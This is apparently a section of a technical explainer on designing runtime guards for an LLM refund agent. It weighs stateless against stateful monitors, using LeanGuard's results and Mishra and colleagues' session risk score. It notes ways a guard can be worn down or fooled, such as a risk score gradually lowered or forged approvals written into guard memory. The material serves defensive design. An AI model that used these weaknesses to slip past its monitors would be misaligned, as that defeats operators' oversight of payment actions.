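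### When a guard should remember

Because stored state causes so many problems, a shop might prefer guards that store nothing. A stateless guard can't reuse an old verdict, and it keeps no score that a customer could gradually lower. It is also easier to test, because a developer can reproduce any decision from a single request.

In LeanGuard's results, 17 of the 33 forbidden calls that took effect without a guard broke a rule about earlier events, for example by making a change before the agent had identified the customer. A checker that saw only the proposed call and the current database would have missed these, about half the total. It could enforce some of these rules if the database recorded events such as a customer's last login, but the check would still depend on stored history.

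The stronger reason to keep memory is that harm can build up over several messages that each look harmless. Mishra and colleagues designed their session score to run alongside single-turn filters rather than replace them. When the score gets too high, it can trigger a warning, extra steps or a stricter policy.

A guard can also be stateless and still see the whole session if it rereads the transcript on every turn. It then reaches each verdict afresh, so a mistake on turn 3 doesn't carry over to turn 4. This worked very well on Mishra and colleagues' benchmark. But a guard that rereads everything in a conversation of n turns processes

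1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

turns in total. This is 36 for a conversation of eight turns and 8,256 for one of 128. The shop also has to keep the transcript on its own server.

The choice can differ for each value. Who can write to a guard's memory matters more than whether the guard has one. LeanGuard keeps its own history, but only the monitor writes to it, so the model and the customer can't add an approval that never happened.

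For the refund assistant, `user_auth`, `refund_limit` and the running total of refunds already exist in other systems, so the runtime can query those systems each time instead of keeping copies. `risk_score` exists only in the conversation, so the runtime has to store it or work it out from the transcript, and the score should only ever make the shop more careful. The customer's confirmation also exists only in the conversation, but it permits a payment, so it needs the tightest limits. It should cover one order and one amount, work only once, and expire soon (after ten minutes in LeanGuard's DTap policies).
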